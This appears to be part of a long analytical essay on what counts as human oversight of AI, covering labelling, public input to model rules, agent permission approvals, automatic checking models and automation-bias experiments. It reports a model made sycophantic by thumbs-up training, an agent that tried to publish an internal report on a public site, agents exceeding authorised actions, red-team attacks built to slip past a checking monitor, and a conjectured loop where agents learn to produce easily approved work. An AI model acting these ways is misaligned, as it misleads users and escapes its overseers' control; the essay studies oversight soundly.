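Withdrawing the update was what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, not oversight of individual outputs. The staff stopped the model from giving more answers of that kind, but people had already read the answers from the weekend. Public labelling is not systemic oversight either, because the public couldn't withdraw the model.

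The ratings also led the model to depart from OpenAI's own rules. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Mitchell and colleagues expect a worse problem when people approve an AI agent's actions. A tired user might approve a confidently worded summary, the developer would treat the approval as success, and the next model would produce more summaries like it. They accept that training on preferences can be part of an oversight system, but only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent.

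### Labelling as anticipatory control

The head of a benefits service who caps automatic reductions at £20 a week controls its letters without reading each one. A labeller also shapes letters in advance, so it may seem arbitrary to count only the head's control as oversight.

Baum and Laux's three conditions for anticipatory control distinguish it from labelling, although labelling can meet two of them in some cases. One requires the person to act on a live process, which rules out labelling before the first release but not ratings that users give while the model is running. The other requires the limits to apply to a particular setting. A general ranking of chatbot answers doesn't meet this condition, but a council could commission labels only for its own housing letters.

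The remaining condition is the ability to inspect and revise. If the head of service finds in the logs that wrong reductions of £15 are getting through, they can lower the cap to £10. A labeller doesn't receive the logs. If she later finds out that the model has learned the wrong thing from her rankings, she can't withdraw them or decide how much they count. She can only submit another label and hope that the developer uses it. Her contribution is therefore closer to design, which the ICO does not accept as meaningful involvement.

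Someone at the developer may well meet all three conditions, as OpenAI's staff did when they watched the GPT-4o update, changed the system prompt and restored the old version. Labels are then part of the material this person works with. If the council gave a panel of tenants the logs and the authority to change the cap, the panel would also exercise anticipatory control, but it would do so by setting limits rather than by labelling.

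### Public participation and legitimacy

Appointed reviewers have a weakness that the five tests don't address. The council selects them, pays them and tells them what a good letter is, and the people who receive the letters have no say in any of this. Those people could reasonably ask why a few employees should decide how a system treats everyone else. Public labelling gives more people some influence.

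OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to get public input of this kind for its Model Spec. Each participant read five to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choice and wrote criteria for a good answer. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

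Researchers and a reasoning model used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The company didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study. It also acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company has made many changes in response to public feedback, and that a broad group of its staff approves the final text.

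The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus drafted a charter of 11 principles and then asked Swiss residents to assess it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that in 71.8 per cent of responses, people said a chatbot should always or definitely follow the principle in question, and that strong disagreement was very rare. Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped to choose. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as one trained on the company's own principles, or better. But the process works by majority rule, so the chosen principles also govern the model for users who reject them.

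These exercises can make a model's rules more legitimate in a way that appointed reviewers can't, but a model with legitimate rules can still write an incorrect letter. An elected council has a mandate for its housing policy, but someone still has to check whether a particular claimant's benefit is right. Similarly, OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. People would still have to look for answers that break the Spec even if everyone had voted for it.

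Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue for a broader meaning of oversight that includes shaping the conditions under which AI systems develop. They argue that people's choices, data contributions and patterns of interaction influence how these systems learn, and they list clicking, sharing, consenting and remaining silent among the acts that shape those conditions. If all of these acts were oversight, however, every system with users would have it, and nobody could complain that a council's letters lacked it.

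The paper itself defines human oversight more narrowly, as the capacity to monitor, interpret and, when required, intervene in complex systems. It adds that many people use AI passively, without the reflection that effective oversight needs. On that definition, a person who clicks without thinking is not yet an overseer. The paper proposes teaching people, from school onwards, to notice when a system needs questioning. That could produce better reviewers, as well as claimants who are quicker to challenge a wrong letter. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing its ideas to later research.

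### What public labelling is good for

Public labelling can improve a model's average behaviour, as contractors' labels did for InstructGPT. Thumbs ratings are also informative. In a small study, *CharacterFlywheel* found that predicted thumbs-up ratings agreed closely with a reward model based on people's direct comparisons of answers. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The danger is giving it too much weight. Meta's system combined its model of users' "Love" reactions with a helpfulness model trained on expert annotations and a model trained to penalise harmful answers.

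Labelling by the general public can also represent more people. The participants in OpenAI's public exercise came from more than 50 countries, a much wider group than InstructGPT's contractors, and could explain their choices in their own languages. However, they had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A developer that wants to know how a reply sounds to people in Kenya or Chile has to ask some of them, because a benefits officer in Britain can't answer for them.

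Finally, labels can show where people disagree, if the developer keeps the individual answers. OpenAI has published its participants' responses for other researchers to study, and recognises that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. A model tuned on the combined score will tend to send every tenant the kind of letter the majority prefers. A council that sees its tenants are split between the warm letter about arrears and the blunt one can put the debt and the deadline at the top with the offer of help beneath, or ask tenants which kind they want.

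## Which borderline cases count as oversight?

Many disputes about borderline cases come from confusion over what a person is overseeing. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft doctors' notes. A doctor who signs each note oversees single outputs. A quality team that reads a sample of last month's notes oversees the system's overall behaviour, provided someone acts on its findings. A committee that decides whether to install the next version of the model oversees its release.

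The five tests apply to all three jobs once we specify what the person must be able to see and stop. The committee needs test results, the knowledge to interpret them and the power to refuse the new version before it goes live. It doesn't need to see any patient's note, but even careful work by the committee can't show that anyone checked the note in a particular patient's file. Baum and colleagues similarly accept design reviews, audits and monitoring after launch as forms of oversight, but limit their own account to the period when a system is running.

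| Case | Oversight of the single output? | Oversight of anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user told to check the answer | No: nobody has given them the job, and they may not know enough | No |
| Doctor or lawyer who signs an AI draft | Yes, if they have what they need to check it | No |
| Tester who attacks a model before release | No: the tester sees only test cases | The release decision, if the tester can block it |
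| Panel that scores sample outputs | No: nothing waits for the panel's verdict | Not by itself: it supplies evidence |
| Staff who sample outputs after release, and auditors | No: too late | The system's behaviour, if they or someone they report to can change it |
| Member of the public who reports an item | No: no power to remove it and no duty to look | No |
| Moderator who removes the item | Yes, but only for people who have not yet seen it | No |
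| Second AI model that checks the first | No: it is a safeguard, but no person sees what it lets through | No |
| Person who approves an agent's actions one at a time | Yes, if they understand the action and it has not yet run | No |
| Person who sets an agent's permissions in advance | No: they don't see the action | The agent's behaviour, if they inspect it and revise the permissions |
| Reviewer who corrects an output before release | Yes | No |
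| Later use of that correction for training | No: this is labelling | No |

### Users and professionals

Chatbot providers commonly warn users that their systems make mistakes and recommend checking important information. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between user and overseer, and that the tools people would need to check answers effectively are "virtually absent".

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to challenge a decision about her benefit. The provider can't count her as its overseer, even if she happens to look the date up. She does see the answer before acting on it, can ignore it, and has a stronger motive than anyone to get the date right. But she asked because she didn't know the deadline, the chatbot's warning only advises her to check, and nobody holds her responsible for checking.

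If the tenant asks a housing adviser instead, and the adviser puts the same question to the same chatbot, her review of the answer can count as oversight. Her employer may require her to compare the answer with the regulations before she passes it on. She then has the competence and the responsibility to check the answer before the tenant receives it.

AI agents are a related case. According to Inside Privacy, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, thinks making end users responsible for governing agents is unlikely to work in all cases, so suppliers may have to build in robust controls before deployment.

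Professionals who sign AI-drafted work have a much stronger claim to count as overseers. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, describe "ambient scribes", which record a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical note. The clinician edits the draft before signing it into the patient's record. She was present at the consultation, has the training to judge the note and is responsible for what she signs, so she passes all five tests.

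A reviewer's signature is weaker evidence of oversight than her position, because it looks the same whether or not she read what she signed. It also can't make up for missing information. A lawyer who has to sign an AI-drafted brief citing six judgments she can't access oversees it only in part, because she can check the argument and the style but not whether the judgments support the argument.

### Before release

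*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes unusually specific tests that Anthropic ran before a release decision. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for several of its plans so that a second AI model checks the agent's actions and the developer no longer has to approve them. Before making the change, Anthropic hired outside testers to attack the new arrangement.

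The British company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened its checking model, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tried another set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The model now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

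Apollo's testers didn't oversee the commands that customers' agents would later run, because they saw only attacks they had built themselves. By Anthropic's account, they found faults and retested the repairs, while Anthropic decided to launch. Their work was evidence for that decision. They would have overseen the release if they had also been able to block it. OpenAI's expert testers lacked that power before the GPT-4o update.

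Such testing can still do more good than many individual reviews. A specialist attacker may find a weakness that an ordinary developer would never recognise, and fixing it protects every later user. But a developer can't use a 7 per cent miss rate, measured across a set of attacks, to determine whether the command now on her screen is safe.

Careful evaluation doesn't count as oversight of outputs either. In one of Jeong and colleagues' studies, a panel of nurse practitioners compared summaries that different models had written for ten past hospital admissions. The panel made 90 judgements in 30 hours, or one every 20 minutes, which is more time than staff on a busy ward could spend on most drafts. However, the result didn't affect any patient's record. The panel showed the researchers which training method produced better summaries, and someone else would have to decide how to act on that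 finding.

### After release

Checking a random sample is better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Suppose a council sends 1,000 letters, 50 of which contain the same kind of error, and an officer reads 50 letters chosen at random the next day. She has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong letter, which may be enough to expose the fault. If only one letter in the 1,000 is wrong, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Even when 50 are wrong, her sample contains only two or three of them on average. No officer has checked the others, and even the ones she finds have already been sent.

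Sampling counts as oversight of the system's behaviour only if the findings reach someone who can change the system. In the statistics course that Faas and colleagues studied, the tutors could see the learning assistant's faults, but only their lecturer could act on them. The lecturer held back the tutors' feedback at first, to check its quality and how it might change the assistant before students were exposed to the changes. That was a sensible precaution, but the tutors' reviews could not change what students were told until the lecturer used the feedback.

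Audits can also uncover faults in the oversight itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest re-examining past approvals and comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. An auditor might find that reviewers have been approving summaries that leave out failed steps. That finding would be a good reason to change the review process, but it would come too late to stop the actions the reviewers had approved.

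When a member of the public reports generated content, the moderator who acts on the report exercises oversight, but the person who made it does not. Suppose someone posts a generated photograph of a flooded hospital, and a neighbour who knows the building reports it as fake. She may be better placed to judge the picture than anyone at the company that runs the site, but she can't take it down, and it isn't her job to watch for fakes. A moderator who examines the picture and removes it has both the power and the job. His decision comes too late for the people who have already seen the picture, so he oversees only its continued publication.

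The site could instead hide any picture automatically after ten reports. This would be a useful alarm, but it would not count as oversight. The ten people who reported a picture would together cause its removal, but no one would have the task of judging it or the power to stop it alone.

### Approving an agent's actions, or setting its limits

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode makes the agent ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A developer oversees such an action if she understands the command, is responsible for the project and can refuse, although she may tire of the prompts. A beginner who can't read the command can also approve or refuse it, but lacks the competence to oversee it.

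An approval covers only what the person saw. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent proposes a plan before editing anything. When the developer approves the plan, she can choose to approve each edit herself or leave the edits to the automatic checker. If she chooses the checker, she has overseen the plan but not the edits.

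How late a review can come and still count as oversight depends on what the action does. Another Claude Code setting lets the agent edit files immediately, and the developer reads the changes afterwards. If she reads them before publishing the code, she can still oversee what users receive. But the same setting lets the agent delete files in its working folder, and if it deletes the only copy of a file, reading about the deletion won't bring it back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken.

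Approving one step can also leave the important decision unexamined. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO told organisations to assess an agent's whole workflow. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions will not necessarily count as meaningful involvement. Suppose an agent reads a claimant's payslips, classifies her overtime, calculates a lower benefit and then asks an officer for permission to post the letter. An officer who sees only the address and the finished letter can stop the posting but can't judge the calculation.

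A second AI model that does the checking can pass four of the five tests. Claude Code's checking model receives each action the rules send to it before the action runs, and can block it. Developers can also measure how well the model performs, and Anthropic reports that it did better than people in the company's own tests. It fails the remaining test, charge, because a model can't answer to a claimant or a court for a bad decision. The model is a safeguard, possibly a better one than a tired person, but a company that relies on it should not report that a human reviewed each action.

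When the checker blocks an action, a person can decide what happens next. In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt, and the software had the user decide what to do. But nobody reviews the actions that the checker classifies as safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "AI-assisted oversight" as a mode of human oversight, a description that fits this incident better than it fits the actions nobody reviews. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

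Setting an agent's permissions in advance does not amount to overseeing its individual decisions. The ICO gives the example of someone who authorises an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount. That person doesn't see a particular purchase before the agent makes it, so they don't oversee that purchase. Baum and Laux explain that advance limits act on the process that produces decisions but do not help cause a particular decision as a veto does.

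Limits can nevertheless address problems that one-at-a-time approval would miss. In Baum and colleagues' example of the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, the agent declines meetings for good reasons, either because the time is taken or because the subject is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader might have approved every refusal, and she notices the pattern only when she reads the log. She can then tell the agent to reserve time for students or to consult her before turning one away.

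Her oversight depends on continuing to read the log and revise the limits. Many permissions fall well short of this. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules let through almost anything. A developer who writes such a rule to get rid of the prompts and never looks at it again has configured the agent but does not oversee it.

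### When a correction becomes training data

Oversight comes closest to labelling when a provider trains a model on reviewers' corrections. Suppose an ambient scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation. After the patient leaves, the laboratory reports a high potassium level, and the doctor adds it to the draft before she signs. This is oversight because the draft lacked something the next doctor would need, and she supplied it before the note took effect.

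Months later, the company that makes the scribe uses the recording and the signed note as a training example. The doctor was right to include her patient's potassium level in the note, but the recording doesn't contain it. Training on this example as it stands adjusts the model to produce similar notes from similar recordings, so it may learn to include laboratory results it hasn't been given, which it would have to invent for other patients.

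Jeong and colleagues found signs that this problem is common. They analysed 30,000 anonymised consultations from several American institutions and more than 50 medical specialties, and estimated that over 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, since the doctor may have examined the patient, spoken to a colleague or seen a result that the model never received.

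The researchers couldn't publish these edits, so they tested the effect with artificial ones. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from a public collection of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. The researchers trained each small model on its own corrected drafts, then measured how much of the clinician's content the new summaries covered and whether the patient's earlier notes supported the statements in them.

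Training on all the edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians had written, but made them less faithful to the records. On an accuracy scale from 1 to 5, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another from 2.92 to 1.95 and the third from 2.32 to 2.14. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the untrained model's version better supported in eight.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 sort the edits and undo those that the earlier notes did not support. Models trained on the filtered drafts kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. In nine of the ten admissions, the nurse practitioners judged the trained models' summaries to be at least as well supported as the untrained models'.

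These results come from simulated edits, and most of the researchers have ties to Abridge AI, which makes clinical documentation software. The sorting was also imperfect. For one of the three models, it matched clinicians' judgments about whether the records supported an edit in 117 of 150 cases. Some edits may have looked unsupported only because the public collection lacked the relevant notes. The size of the effect could therefore differ in a real hospital, but its cause doesn't depend on the simulation, because a model can't learn to find information that its inputs don't contain.

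The filter also shows why the correction and its reuse are separate acts. A company that applied the filter to the potassium example would delete the result from the training copy, while the patient's record would have to keep it. The doctor decides what the record contains, but the company decides which of her edits to keep, undo or ignore in training, and she may never find out. She can't see or stop the notes that the retrained model writes for other doctors, so for those notes she is a labeller.

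Approvals are even harder to reuse as labels than corrections are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A refusal can be ambiguous too, because the user may object to one action or to the whole approach. The user's click clearly determines whether the action runs, but as a label it could mean several things. A doctor's signature on an unchanged draft is ambiguous in the same way, because she may have thought the draft was excellent or just good enough to sign when she was tired.

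In Britain, the reuse may also need its own legal justification. The Legal 500 reports the ICO's view that finding a new use for personal information doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose, and that processing solely for "internal, commercial product development" is unlikely to qualify as scientific research. A hospital's legal grounds for letting a doctor correct a patient's note may therefore not cover a supplier training a model on the corrected note.

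The hospital and the supplier should therefore record the two acts separately. The oversight record should include the draft, the signed note, the doctor's name, the time she signed and, where it isn't obvious, her reason for the change. The training record should include the edits the supplier kept or undid, the person who approved their use and the version of the model trained on them. If both acts go into one field marked "reviewed by a clinician", the supplier could apply that label to next year's model, and a hospital that buys the model might think a clinician has already checked the notes the model writes.

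## Do reviewers who meet the definition catch errors?

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some, because the researcher then knows how many there are and can count how many get through. Ordinary records are harder to interpret. If a benefits officer approves 97 of every 100 letters, she may be careless, or the model may have got 97 right.

In experiments with planted errors, participants roughly meet the five tests. They can see the output, have the time and power to reject it, and usually know the subject, but many still accept the faulty output.

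### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group they were marking.

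Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given flawed ones.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the averages include those who didn't.

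However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct answers helping the first group rather than wrong answers misleading the second. The trial was also small, and it scored diagnoses, so it can't show how often doctors noticed errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

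The effect was even larger in an experiment with an older kind of system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

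The experiment used no real AI product, and the suggestions were single ratings rather than generated text. It therefore measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious.

### Developers who approve an agent's commands

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 per cent. Neither figure shows how many errors people miss, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, but a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else.

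Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command to test whether the tester would catch it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the request. The AI model that Anthropic uses for automatic command checks blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

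Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the model had allowed. It follows that both caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Together, the model and the testers would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the model alone. The testers were weakest where a second check would have been most useful, refusing only about 5 per cent of the commands that the model let through.

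The company that ran this comparison was about to make automatic checking its default, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The design may also have understated how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not that anyone was measuring how they handled dangerous commands, so it is doubtful that they met the charge test, one of the five in the definition. A developer who has been told that catching such commands is her job might do better.

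Anthropic's earlier account contains some evidence that more careful reviewers catch errors. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent went beyond what an employee had authorised, and it found some of them because the employee refused the action. An earlier version of the checking model missed about nine of the 52 (17 per cent). Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully checks every action would arguably be worse off handing the job to the model.

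Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent where the model checked them. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own settings and another AI model graded the harm.

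Approving a command takes a few seconds, but reviewing a program means reading it, and the evidence on that task is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed experienced developers about overseeing coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to show what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. Interviews can reveal these habits but can't measure how many faults they let through. The first shortcut suggests a problem with the 39 per cent figure, because developers who pay close attention to the plan may read the code less closely.

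### Evidence from everyday use

Health professionals often make little use of AI drafts in their daily work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system who could use AI drafts to reply to patients. The professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that adoption was also low in other live pilots, where clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

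*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in a real clinical setting. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classification program did barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

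This is good evidence that doctors don't adopt whatever a model writes, but weaker evidence about whether they catch errors. A doctor may ignore a draft because it is too long, without noticing that the dose in it is wrong. She may also read the drafts she does use, one in five, less carefully than the others.

The evidence that review works is clearer for clinical notes produced by speech recognition. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The notes were transcripts, not summaries composed by a language model. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a doctor who was in the room may remember what she said. Omissions may be particularly difficult to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice what is missing.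 A model that summarises a consultation can leave out an allergy and still produce a note that reads well.

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports research in which adding a person to check an AI system lowered performance when the system alone was better than people. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate.

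When most outputs are correct, a reviewer who occasionally makes a correct one wrong can add more errors than she removes. Suppose a council's model writes 1,000 letters to claimants and gets 20 wrong. An officer corrects half of the wrong letters but introduces an error into 2 per cent of the correct ones. She removes ten errors and adds about 20, leaving about 30 wrong letters instead of 20. A study that reports only how many planted errors reviewers caught would not show the errors they introduced.

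### Why reviewers miss errors

The term "automation bias" describes what happened in these experiments more than it explains it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* identifies some conditions that make the bias stronger. People defer more when an output is harder to check independently, and junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An officer who has to open three other systems to verify a benefit figure will therefore be more likely to accept it, and a paragraph explaining how the model reached the figure may increase the officer's trust in it even when it is wrong.

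The order in which people see things also matters, because once someone has seen an answer, their own estimate tends to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong when doctors first saw a language model's explanation. This is a problem for AI drafting because a reviewer almost always starts with the draft. The officer, for example, reads "your benefit will fall by £40 a week" before she opens the payslips, so she already has an answer in mind when she checks them.

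Repeated approvals tire reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people, but it is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in these studies. Fatigue can also lead people to stop reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

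Boredom may be a problem as well as tiredness. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months found the workload manageable overall, but several called the work tiring or boring, and one eventually didn't want to read the conversations any more. Another realised that they had treated the same thing as a fault in one conversation and as the opposite in the next. The tutors minded the time less when they thought their reviews would improve the assistant. They also liked a new filter that let them choose more interesting conversations, though these don't necessarily contain mistakes by the assistant. The study didn't count missed errors, so it can't show whether bored tutors missed more of them.

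*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, lists time pressure, financial incentives and long shifts among the factors that can make automation bias worse. These effects are plausible, but the trial did not test them because it varied only whether the advice contained errors.

Language models add a further difficulty, because their mistakes are as well written as everything else. A careless human letter often contains a misspelt name or an unfinished sentence, but a model's letter with the wrong benefit figure may have no such warning signs. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. It is less certain that fluency makes trained reviewers miss more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that generative models increase automation bias in medicine, but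 notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test of fluency's effect would give reviewers the same error in polished and in clumsy prose.

The oldest explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial automation in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues explain her "irony of automation", the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. A benefits officer who calculates 30 awards a week knows the overtime rule well, but after two years of approving a model's calculations, she may have forgotten the rule and know only what the figures usually look like.

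The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, which fits Bainbridge's reasoning. If expertise protects reviewers, losing it should make them worse. But the experiment didn't test whether using AI erodes expertise. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of skill loss from several fields, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence falls well short of showing that an officer will overlook more wrong figures next year than she does now.

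Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it carries out a long plan. The Pakistani doctors' results suggest that a short course isn't enough to protect people from wrong advice, but people might still adapt over years of use.

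### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that a law requiring human reviewers could do harm if they miss many errors. Such a law assumes that people can provide the oversight it requires. If they can't, the law still reassures the public and the officials who buy the system, so it can make a flawed system look legitimate.

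For example, a council might learn that a model gets one benefit letter in ten wrong. It would hesitate to use the model without a reviewer, but if an officer checks each letter, the purchase looks responsible and complies with the rules. If the officer catches few of the errors, claimants receive almost as many wrong letters as they would have without her, and the council can blame her. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

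The experiments support the first part of this argument, at least for people who review in ordinary conditions. They don't test the second part, about how organisations behave. The employers in the ICO's recruitment report show that an organisation can sincerely believe humans are deciding when they mostly aren't, but they don't show that a legal requirement caused the belief. And without such a rule, some councils might use the same model with nobody checking it.

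Some critics of Green's conclusion would argue for better review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives this argument some experimental support. In a second randomised trial, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

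So doctors' deference can be reduced, although the true improvement could be very small. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models. A doctor who checks a red case more carefully is using it well, but one who simply trusts green is deferring to those models instead of ChatGPT, and would be misled whenever they shared ChatGPT's mistake.

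Others would add institutional checks so that a claimant's protection doesn't depend on one person's attention. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a council needs more than a named reviewer to show that its oversight is effective. Someone has to measure how many wrong letters still go out and be able to change the process when there are too many.

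The last option is to not deploy the system. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's point that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system effectively, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. If the model got 1,000 of every 10,000 letters wrong and the council's officers caught errors no more often than Anthropic's testers did, the council would still send out about 860 wrong letters. It should compare that figure with the number of errors its staff make when they write the letters themselves. If the staff make far fewer, an officer's signature on each letter is not a good reason to keep the model.

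Green's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that requires only that a person be present. It is weaker against a rule that requires evidence that the person's checks work and lets a regulator stop the system if they don't.

### When careless approvals become training data

Poor review could also affect future outputs if careless approvals of an agent's work train the next model to produce work that gets more approvals. This could happen without anyone intending it, because people who approve work without checking it can approve work that is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues expect the resulting summaries and easily skimmed plans to weaken review further, creating a feedback loop. They call the loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others.

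| Link in the loop | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated review makes people less careful | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Supported within a single session |
| Developers treat approvals as success | Mitchell and colleagues note that developers commonly train on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how often users disapprove | The practice exists; how much careless approval enters training is unknown |
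| Training on approval rewards pleasing outputs over correct ones | OpenAI judged that thumbs ratings had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Some evidence for chat ratings, not for agents' permission requests |
| Agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | No direct test | Conjecture |
| That work makes reviewers more careless still | People prefer agreeable models and can mistake fluency for accuracy | Conjecture as a complete cycle |

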